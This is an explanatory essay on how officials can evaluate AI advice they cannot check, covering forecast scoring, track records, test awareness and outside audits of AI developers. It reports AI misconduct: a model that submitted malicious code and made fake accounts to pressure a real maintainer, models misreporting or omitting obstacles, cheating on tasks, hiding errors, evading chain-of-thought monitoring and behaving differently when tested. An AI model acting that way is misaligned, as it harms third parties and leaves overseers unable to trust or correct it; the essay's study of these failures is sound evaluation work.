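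Extra models are more useful for flagging doubtful answers than for settling them by vote. Kohli's panel was right 91% of the time when it was unanimous and 63% when it was split, so a department could send the split cases to its experts first.

Using different methods seems to reduce shared errors more. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, had five general-purpose language model set-ups label tweets as civil or uncivil. They also trained a small classifier of a different design on labelled examples. On average, any two of the language models shared 52% of the mistakes that either made, while a language model and the classifier shared only 24%. The classifier correctly labelled 182 of the 298 tweets that all five language models got wrong, but a majority vote of all six would still have mislabelled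 those 182.

When a different method gives a different answer, somebody has to investigate why. If nine analyses use the contact-tracing records and a tenth measures virus particles in classroom air, the tenth deserves far more than a tenth of the minister's attention. Eigner and colleagues also recommend combining tools that are trusted for different reasons, though they say they are assuming that such tools fail in different cases.

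Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing Bayesian belief networks from safety engineering. Such a network is a diagram that gives each claim or assumption a probability and draws arrows from it to whatever depends on it. For the ten reports, the analyst would draw one node for the shared assumption, give it a 90% chance of being true and connect it to all ten. The network would then produce the ratio of 4 to 1, and the laboratory head could see that testing this assumption would be more useful than an eleventh report. But someone has to think of an assumption before drawing it, so it would be sensible to add a node for a shared flaw that nobody has identified. The probabilities are also often guesses.

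A few decisive experiments can provide stronger evidence than many papers. If 95% of safe systems and 5% of unsafe ones would pass a test that did not rely on the shared assumption, a pass would favour safety by 19 to 1, far more than the ten reports together. Fewer pieces of evidence are also easier to combine. However, if an AI agent chooses which experiments matter most, the laboratory has to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues propose that an agent could instead condense a large body of research into a few new studies. Developers would score these studies by how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from them. People could check the new studies more easily, but a faithful condensation would repeat any error that the original papers shared.

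For the minister, the decisive experiment is the school lottery, which relies on neither the contact-tracing records nor the published filter study.

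## Track records and forecasts that can be scored

The minister can learn something about an AI system by checking how often it has been right, even if she follows none of its reasoning. Her officials would ask it for many forecasts, record the probability it gives each time, and compare these probabilities with what happens. Goldman thought track record might be a novice's best evidence. By putting it in numbers, the officials can work out how good a record is and how much it proves.

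### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen as often as their probabilities imply. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days for which they gave a 70% chance of rain. The Brier score rewards both calibration and knowledge. For one yes-or-no question it is

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

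Suppose two advisers, Ames and Burke, each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Ames is 80% confident in every answer, and Burke is 99% confident. Ames scores 0.04 on each right answer and 0.64 on each wrong one, which averages 0.16. Burke scores almost 0 on the right answers but 0.98 on each wrong one, which averages 0.196. If the minister acted only on advice given with at least 95% confidence, she would act on everything Burke told her and be wrong one time in five.

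Good calibration alone is not enough. A third adviser, Cole, also gets 80 right, but her confidence varies. She is 90% confident on 60 questions and gets 54 of them right, and 65% confident on the other 40 and gets 26 right. Ames and Cole are both perfectly calibrated, but Cole has a better score, 0.145, because she can tell the minister which answers are less likely to be right.

Squaring the difference gives advisers a reason to report the probability they believe. An adviser who believes an event has probability q but reports p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. If the score were the absolute difference, an adviser who was 80% sure would do best by claiming 100%.

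A low score may not show skill. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which scores language models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, points out that a constant forecast can do well when one outcome is much more common than the other. If 5% of school districts have an outbreak in any given week, someone who forecasts 5% for every district scores 0.0475 without knowing anything about any of them. The minister should therefore ask how much better the system did than a simple rule on the same questions.

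### How many cases a record needs

Nine right answers out of ten sounds good, but a system that is right only 80% of the time would do at least that well 38% of the time. To tell a system that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time, a department needs about 83 scored cases:

n = ((1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.9 × 0.1)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8))² ≈ 83

The 1.645 limits the worse system's chance of passing to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the better system an 80% chance of passing, which makes this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. The department would set a pass mark of 73 right answers out of 83. Smaller differences need far longer records, and telling 95% accuracy from 94% takes about 3,300 cases.

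It also takes many cases to show that an error rate is low. A system that makes a mistake in 1% of cases has a 4.9% chance of getting through 300 cases without one (0.99³⁰⁰). Supporting a claim that the error rate is below 1%, with the usual 95% confidence, therefore takes about 300 cases with no errors. If there is one error, it takes about 475.

These figures assume that the cases are independent. If 300 forecasts all concern the same winter, one unexpected virus can make many of them wrong at once. By the formula for correlated analyses, an average correlation of 0.01 between their errors makes the 300 forecasts equivalent to about 75 independent ones.

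Leaders cannot build such a record for rare, momentous decisions. An AI laboratory that releases four major systems a year would need 75 years to collect 300 release decisions, and the last systems would have little in common with the first. It would need about 30,000 decisions without a catastrophe as evidence that fewer than one in 10,000 leads to one. A health minister may face only one new respiratory virus in her career. At most, the laboratory and the minister can have a record on more common questions and some reason to think that those questions are similar to the rare ones.

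### How a hurricane model earned trust

Hurricane forecasting is probably the best example of people learning to trust an AI system whose reasoning they cannot follow. Every six hours during a storm, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts the position of the storm's centre and the strength of its winds up to five days ahead. After the season, it scores these official forecasts and the computer models its forecasters consult. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes this scoring for 2025.

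The error of a track forecast is the distance between the predicted position and the "best track", the position that analysts settle on after the storm. The center then calculates skill as a percentage:

100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

The baseline is a simple model that uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, but no data on the current state of the atmosphere. Its error also falls when a season's storms are easy to predict, so forecasters do not get credit for luck. The center also compares models only on forecasts that all of them made, so skipping difficult storms cannot improve a model's average.

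In 2025 the center used AI-based weather models in its daily work for the first time. The table gives the average track errors, in nautical miles, of Google DeepMind's model and its rivals.

| Ocean and lead time | DeepMind | Official forecast | Baseline | Forecasts compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 3 days | 66.5 | 81.4 | 293.5 | 103 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 173.1 | 168.5 | 428.8 | 59 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 45.3 | 52.6 | 230.9 | 87 |
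| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 87.3 | 111.9 | 403.7 | 49 |

For three-day forecasts in the Atlantic, DeepMind's skill was 77% and the official forecast's was 72%. The US government's main global weather model missed by 128.6 nautical miles. The five-day comparison in the Atlantic is much less certain, because the 59 forecasts covered at most 11 named storms, and forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to have similar errors.

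A second season has strengthened the case. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported in September that DeepMind's model was ahead of the official track forecasts in both oceans. The meteorologist Michael Lowry put its lead at up to 30% for five-day forecasts. These figures are provisional, since the center did not publish its full report on the 2025 season until the following March.

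James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center, told Michigan Public (2025) that AI forecasting models use no physics and instead find subtle patterns in historical records. Nobody at the center could have checked those patterns one by one. According to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, the center and its partners thoroughly tested the AI tools before using any for operational decisions, then introduced them as guidance for forecasters.

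Forecasters still write the official forecast, choose how much weight to give each model and issue the warnings. They have good reasons not to hand over everything. DeepMind's model only equalled the official three-day forecast of wind strength in the Atlantic, and it did worse in the eastern Pacific, where its average error was 12.9 knots, compared with 10.5 for the official forecast. Its success in predicting storms' tracks is therefore weak evidence of how well it predicts their strength.

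The center also uses its past errors to show the public how uncertain its forecasts are. On its maps, a cone shows where the centre of the storm will probably go. The cone is made from circles along the forecast track, each sized so that two-thirds of the center's forecast errors from the previous five years would fall inside. For 2026, the Atlantic circle has a radius of 95 nautical miles at three days and 200 at five. A department with enough scored estimates could put a range around a new one in the same way.

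It has that track record because each season produces dozens or hundreds of forecasts, the outcomes are known within five days, and everyone agrees on how to measure them. School filters have none of these advantages.

### Forecasting contests

AI systems now forecast elections, oil prices and epidemics about as well as very good human forecasters. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on a public forecasting platform, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Questions included the price of crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. The winning developer says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his system. However, the human entrants are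 not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

A separate Metaculus contest compares the ten best AI systems, or bots, with ten professional forecasters who have excellent records. In its spring edition, Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that bots could not copy them, and selected the ten bots by their scores on other questions. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' probabilities. The professionals' lead on a question is

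100 × ln(professionals' probability for what happened ÷ bots' probability for what happened)

In the second quarter of 2025, professional forecasters led the bots by an average of 20 points, which is like giving an outcome 80% when the bots gave it 65%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the lead was down to 1.25 points by spring 2026 and 0.26 by summer. The summer gap is like 80% against 79.8% and could easily be chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every individual bot, down from nine in spring. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so adding weaker forecasters made the bots' team much worse.

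The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment, a company that sells their forecasts, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. The human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, though superforecasters normally discuss questions and update their answers. The institute had already acknowledged that its adjustment for the old data becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

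Good Judgment's more important objection is that an AI system may be copying prediction-market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. A system that repeats the market price will score well wherever there is a market, but there is no prediction market on the minister's filters. A department should therefore score a system on questions without a market price, or at least check whether its forecasts are more accurate than the market's.

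A forecaster with a good average score can also do badly on particular subjects. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that language models' accuracy and calibration depend on the kind of question, and that giving them recent news made them worse in some fields, partly because they put too much weight on rumours. Forecasts about AI itself have been poor. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, which underestimated its progress. One such miss is weak evidence, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But these forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, which looks more like a shared bias than bad luck. The head of an AI laboratory should pay more attention to that record than to the same forecasters' scores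 on elections.

### How often models guess

Contests require every entrant to give a probability, but an AI system answering an official's question can also say that it does not know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests factual recall and measures how often models decline to answer instead of guessing. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. In tests from autumn 2026, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort. It was 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

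These rates measure wrong answers as a share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not of all the answers it gives. Suppose two models each answer 65 questions in 100 correctly. A model with a rate of 59% gives wrong answers to about 21 of the other 35 and declines 14, so 24% of the answers it gives are wrong. A model with a rate of 4% gives one or two wrong answers, or about 2% of the answers it gives. An official who cannot tell which answers are guesses would be much safer with the second model, although both answer the same number of questions correctly.

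A model can easily achieve a low rate by refusing to answer, so the department also needs to know how many questions it gets right. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the test, at 68%. The test measures recall, and a research system that can look things up may have less need to guess. It may also behave differently when an official asks for a complete report and leaves it no natural place to write "unknown".

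### From four months to ten years

The Metaculus Cup runs for four months, but governments often need forecasts for years ahead. Forecasts of more distant events are usually less accurate. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters did as well on events 300 days away as ordinary forecasters did on events 60 days away. It also quotes a forecaster at the AI company Mantic who thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, although nobody has been able to test this properly.

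Forecasting habits that win short contests may fail over longer periods. In its standard instructions, Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world changes slowly most of the time. This is good advice for forecasts a few months ahead, and 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring contest came out "no". But an event with a 5% chance of happening in any four-month period has a 79% chance of happening within ten years.

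One remedy is to ask for intermediate predictions. Before the minister buys the filters, her officials could ask what the analysis implies for December. Suppose virus levels in classroom air have an 80% chance of falling by a third if the analysis is right, and a 40% chance if it is wrong. A fall of that size would double the odds that the analysis is right. A prediction that most schools will have installed their filters by then would be useless, because it is about as likely to come true whether the analysis is right or wrong. Officials should choose the predictions, because a system could improve its record by choosing easy ones.

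Even a well-chosen early success may not lead to the intended final result. Cleaner classroom air will not prevent many infections if pupils catch the virus on the bus, and filters that work in the first winter may be clogged by the second.

Officials can also check whether long-term forecasts contradict each other. A system should not give a 70% chance that an event will happen by 2028 and a 50% chance that it will not. The paper on OpenForecaster, a small language model trained to forecast, reports that training reduced such contradictions in predictions up to 2028 by 44% on one measure and 19% on another. But consistent forecasts can still be wrong. Someone who gives 90% to an event and 10% to its opposite is consistent even if the event's true chance is 5%.

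### Questions whose answers already exist

A department can sometimes test a model's predictions without waiting for new outcomes. It can take research finished after the model's training data end, show the model the question and the method, and ask it to predict the result. For the school filters, officials might collect 100 recent trials of ways to reduce infections in schools and withhold the findings. They could then score 100 predictions in an afternoon, more than the 83 needed to tell 90% from 80%.

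Forecasting companies use the same method. Hindustan Times reports that they give their systems snapshots of old data, which lets the companies repeat a past forecast as often as they like with different instructions. The Financial Times tested an AI system this way on US interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards, with controls to keep out later information. According to Good Judgment, the system only matched the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices.

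The main danger is that the answer leaks to the system being tested. Researchers may have announced a trial's findings at a conference a year before publication, or a search tool may return a newer page. Officials can compare scores on results from before and after the end of the training data, as *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* does for market questions. If the system does much better on the older results, its training data probably contained some of them. Even if the scores are similar, some of the newer results may have leaked.

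The collection of trials may also be unrepresentative. Journals tend to prefer positive findings, so a system could score well by predicting that everything works. The collection also includes only studies that somebody managed to finish. A system's results on a hundred six-month trials give a fairly good idea of how it would do on the next one, but not of how well it would predict the effects of school policy over 20 years. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the ideal test would remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI system and then ask it to forecast them. Such a system would have much less text to learn from, so a poor result might only reflect its weaker training.

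### Forecasts about the option not taken

Policy advice usually forecasts both what will happen if the minister buys the filters and what will happen if she doesn't. Her officials can score only the forecast for the option she chooses.

Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems also did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement, but think the systems are still behind the best superforecasters.

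An accurate conditional forecast can even point the wrong way. Suppose severe and mild winters are equally likely, and filters always cut infections by a quarter:

| Winter | Chance that the minister buys filters | Infections per 1,000 pupils without filters | With filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80% | 400 | 300 |
| Mild | 20% | 100 | 75 |

If the minister buys filters, the winter is probably severe, and a perfect forecaster would expect 255 infections (0.8 × 300 + 0.2 × 75). If she does not, the forecaster would expect 160. Both forecasts are correct, but comparing them would suggest that filters make children ill. The minister needs to know how filters would change the number of infections in the same winter. Astral Codex Ten suggests asking AI systems for many conditional forecasts that hold other factors fixed, such as the severity of the winter. This works only if somebody thinks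 of the right factors.

The Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see both outcomes. Success there would be some evidence that a system can tell causes from coincidences, but the game has fixed rules and far fewer surprises than a real institution such as a school system.

### Good answers only where somebody keeps score

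Two systems with identical scores on 500 short-term questions may give advice of very different quality on a ten-year question. Developers select systems by their scores, so they can choose one that reads the news quickly and follows market prices but isn't good at long-term policy. Another system might give good long-term advice only when it expects somebody to check.

A system might answer well only when it expects its answer to be scored. To guard against this, a department can ask all its questions in the same form and choose which ones to score by lottery after the answers are in. The system would then have a reason to answer carefully whenever a question could be chosen. But it may be able to identify questions whose answers can never be scored. For those, the department would need to know why the system answers well on other questions, as well as how often it does.

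## Testing the system that produced the result

To find out why a system answers well, a department has to examine the system as well as its answers. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which looks at a piece of work, from process-focused evaluation, which looks at whatever produced it. For example, a student checking whether a string theory textbook is accurate can work through the equations, which is output-focused, or find out who wrote the book and how other physicists reviewed it, which is process-focused.

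Most judgements combine the two. Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob doesn't seem capable of inventing such a story. If Bob were far cleverer, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. The same goes for reviewing research. Suppose 100 results in 1,000 are wrong, and reviewers pass every correct result and catch 90% of honest mistakes but only 10% of deliberately hidden ones. If all the mistakes are honest, about 99% of the results that pass are correct. If all are deliberately hidden, about 91% are. Reviewers therefore need to know something about the author to tell which figure applies.

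The minister can check the cost of the filters without knowing anything about the AI system, because her staff can add it up again. But they can barely check the estimate for the next two winters, so her confidence in it has to come mostly from what she knows about the system. Carlsmith points out that people often have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good work. They have much less evidence of this kind about AI.

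### From work people can check to work they cannot

The usual argument for trusting a system on work that nobody can check is that it was honest and competent on work that people did check. For this to be a good argument, four things have to be true:

- The unchecked work needs the same abilities that the tests measured.
- The system pursues the same goal in both kinds of work, and it is the goal people want.
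- The system cannot tell when people are able to check, or it behaves the same way when it can.
- The department tested the version it uses, with the same tools and instructions.

Training on a substitute task can make the argument fail even if the system has no plan to deceive anyone. If its developers rewarded reviewers' approval, the system may have learned to give correct figures where reviewers could check them and persuasive ones where they could not. It would be seeking approval in both cases, which is not the goal the minister wanted, and tests with checkable answers would not reveal this. Some evidence suggests that training has this effect. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions joint work with OpenAI in which models could increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as training went on.

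A separate problem is that the system may recognise when it is being tested. Suppose it recognises 90% of test questions as tests and answers those honestly, but misreports half the time when it thinks a question is real. Each test question then has a 5% chance (0.1 × 0.5) of revealing a misreport, so the department needs 59 questions for a 95% chance of catching at least one. If the system recognises 99% of test questions, the department needs 598.

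A system that aims to mislead would try to do well on tests, because good results win it trust. Good results would then be about as likely from a scheming system as from an honest one, so by Goldman's arithmetic they would be no evidence of honesty. Carlsmith accepts that studying behaviour doesn't work on a system that successfully manipulates the evidence, so developers have to detect or prevent scheming by other means. He thinks tests of behaviour can be extremely informative if developers can do that.

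He also describes a way to test whether good performance carries over to harder problems. Researchers train a system on physics problems of difficulty 1 and test it at difficulty 2, which they can also check. If it does well, that is some evidence that it will do well at difficulty 3, which they cannot check. The test is limited because researchers can still check the answers at difficulty 2. Success there shows that the system can cope with harder problems, but it is little evidence of what the system does when nobody could catch a mistake.

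### Tests of competence and honesty

The simplest test uses problems whose answers officials know and the system cannot look up. This measures competence quite well. To measure honesty, officials should include problems whose true answer is unwelcome. They might give the system data from a failed school health scheme that the minister had championed, mention her enthusiasm for it, and see whether the system reports the failure.

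Officials can also ask the same question in different ways. In one session they ask what share of infections the filters would prevent, and in another what share would still happen with the filters running. If the answers are 24% and 85%, at least one is wrong, because they should add up to 100%. Officials learn less from consistent answers, such as 24% and 76%, because a system can repeat the same mistake in every wording. They can also vary who seems to be asking. If the estimate rises when the question seems to come from a supporter of filters, it depends partly on what the reader wants to hear.

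Another test is whether a system reports that it has not finished a task. The department could set 50 tasks, make ten of them impossible by removing a necessary file, and count how many of the ten the system reports as done. Alizadeh and colleagues used impossible reproductions in this way.

Developers publish some of their own results on this in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and faults. In its card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted at length in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". That is a serious fault in a system that writes summaries for ministers. An official would need to know how often it happens on the department's own kind of task, because a model that omits an obstacle in one report in 500 calls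 for different precautions from one that does so in one report in five.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had begun during its training to leave instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors from users.

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced AI models, assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), an automated summary of that work, reports that 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating. The figure is second-hand, and the companies have released newer models since. If it is about right, anyone who counted those successes without checking how the agents achieved them would have been misled about one time in six.

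Finally, researchers can look inside the system. The easiest part to read is the chain of thought, the text a model generates as it works towards an answer. This might show that a system identified the 500 untraced infections and deliberately left them out. But like a model's other explanations, it may not reflect what produced the answer. It may also become less useful if models get better at evading monitoring of their chain of thought. OpenAI's card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at this than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

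Other researchers study the numerical activity inside the model. Carlsmith argues that if they could tell from this activity what a system was trying to do, they would have strong evidence of whether it was acting in good faith, even when nobody could judge its work. Nobody can reliably identify a system's aims this way yet, but weaker tools that ruled out some kinds of deception would also help.

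### What a model says and what it does

Asking a system how it would behave isn't enough, as an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows. In July 2026, AISI was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could hack. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and it had access to the real internet. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

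Mythos 5 had referred to the people it attacked as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the model. They took the summary of earlier work that it relied on just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With each version of the summary, they either let the model continue in a simulation without internet access or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

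After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. But when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models, all from Anthropic. Either way, a department cannot establish that a system is honest by interviewing it. A system may answer correctly that researchers should always report missing data, and then leave 500 untraced infections out of its analysis. Officials would learn more by removing some data and checking whether the system reports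 that it is missing.

The researchers also looked at how the models justified themselves. For instance, Mythos 5 found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project and concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that it comes from training that rewards finishing the task. That explanation is uncertain because they had little information about how developers trained the models.

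Such reasoning can mislead anyone who reads a chain of thought to check for bad intentions. In a similar incident, Anthropic's monitoring would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. An AI system trying to finish a filter analysis might likewise produce a plausible reason for ignoring the untraced infections, and an official who read its notes would find no sign of dishonesty.

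### When a better score may mean a better guess

Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to measure how common the behaviour is. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the task.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
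| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 appear to have improved greatly, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement is better behaviour and how much is better recognition of tests. GPT-5.5's zero is also ambiguous, because when the model didn't attack, its reasoning mainly cited practical obstacles. It might attack more often where attacking is easier.

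GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because the model's output described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs. Its behaviour might differ if it treated them as real. The researchers still recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, since some models also label real use as a simulation. That seems right, because bad behaviour counts against a system even if it identified the situation as a test, though good behaviour would then be much weaker evidence in its favour.

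These exercises show that test awareness already affects how much developers and governments can learn from tests of leading models. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra. All of the exercises involved hacking, so they do not show how often AI systems misreport research.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A health department can test the finished system it buys. But it has to rely on the developer, or on outsiders whom the developer lets in, to study unreleased models, training records and the logs of how the developer's own staff use AI.

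Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. It based this partly on claims that the models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment. Anthropic rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

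METR reviewed this case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training worked. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

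METR's reason for agreeing that the risk is low matters because it gets weaker as models become more capable, whereas evidence of good alignment might carry over to the next model. A board that heard only that METR agrees would miss this.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report. These led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than an outside expert would conclude from the public version alone.

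Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they depended on what the company had chosen to write down. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after its feedback. The publication of such a critical review is some evidence that Anthropic did not abuse its veto, but readers would not know about a review that a company had blocked.

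### How outside assessors get in

Anthropic and OpenAI have both since agreed to let assessors work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

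The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes METR's terms. The details of Apollo's terms come from its own announcement, UA.News and the extracts quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
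| Access | Office space, company hardware and roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Relevant code, data, training results and intermediate versions of models |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Material OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Agreed claims, models and periods |
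| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can question them publicly | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence, and Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A delay can matter as much as a redaction if the company releases the model in the meantime. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that all developers allow timely publication and private interviews with staff.

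OpenAI's terms are weak on interviews. Apollo may interview only employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest others. It cannot publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose any refusal to confirm. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to staff. She argues that employees help assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

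In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Zvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of that promise, and he seems to be right. Anthropic's terms for METR come closer, but they do not apply to all of Anthropic's evaluators. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

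Some of the work at OpenAI could improve the tests themselves. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating). According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will study alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Goodfire analyses what happens inside models during training.

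Both companies choose who assesses them. Anthropic says that assessors should not hold shares in the company they assess, which removes one conflict of interest. But an assessor who wants to be invited back still has a reason to avoid offending the company. Having a regulator choose the assessors would remove that reason.

### More access, but less that readers can check

For a second review, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, they agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this kind of risk.

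Anthropic redacted the most important evidence about the speed-up, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too.

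That may be a good reason, but it leaves outside readers in the position of Hardwig's layperson, who has to trust that the expert has good reasons. METR did have the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information. Such a disclosure at least lets a regulator see which conclusions it is taking on trust and ask to see the evidence in private.

### What a system should show before people defer to it

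Ryan Greenblatt's February 2026 essay for Redwood Research, *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, describes what AI systems would need to be like before people could safely rely on them for work nobody can check. It concerns an extreme case in which AI systems do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, deal with outside dangers and make strategic decisions. Greenblatt adds that people can also defer on some tasks and keep others, which is closer to what a minister would do.

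Greenblatt's first requirement is that the systems are not scheming and remain open to correction by the people in charge. They must also make a faithful effort on huge, open-ended tasks that are very different from anything people could check in training or testing. They need to handle confusing conceptual work, anticipate safety problems, and make good strategic choices with little feedback, so skill at proofs and programming would not be enough. Greenblatt calls part of this "wisdom", meaning the ability to form accurate beliefs even in fields where mistakes are rarely discovered.

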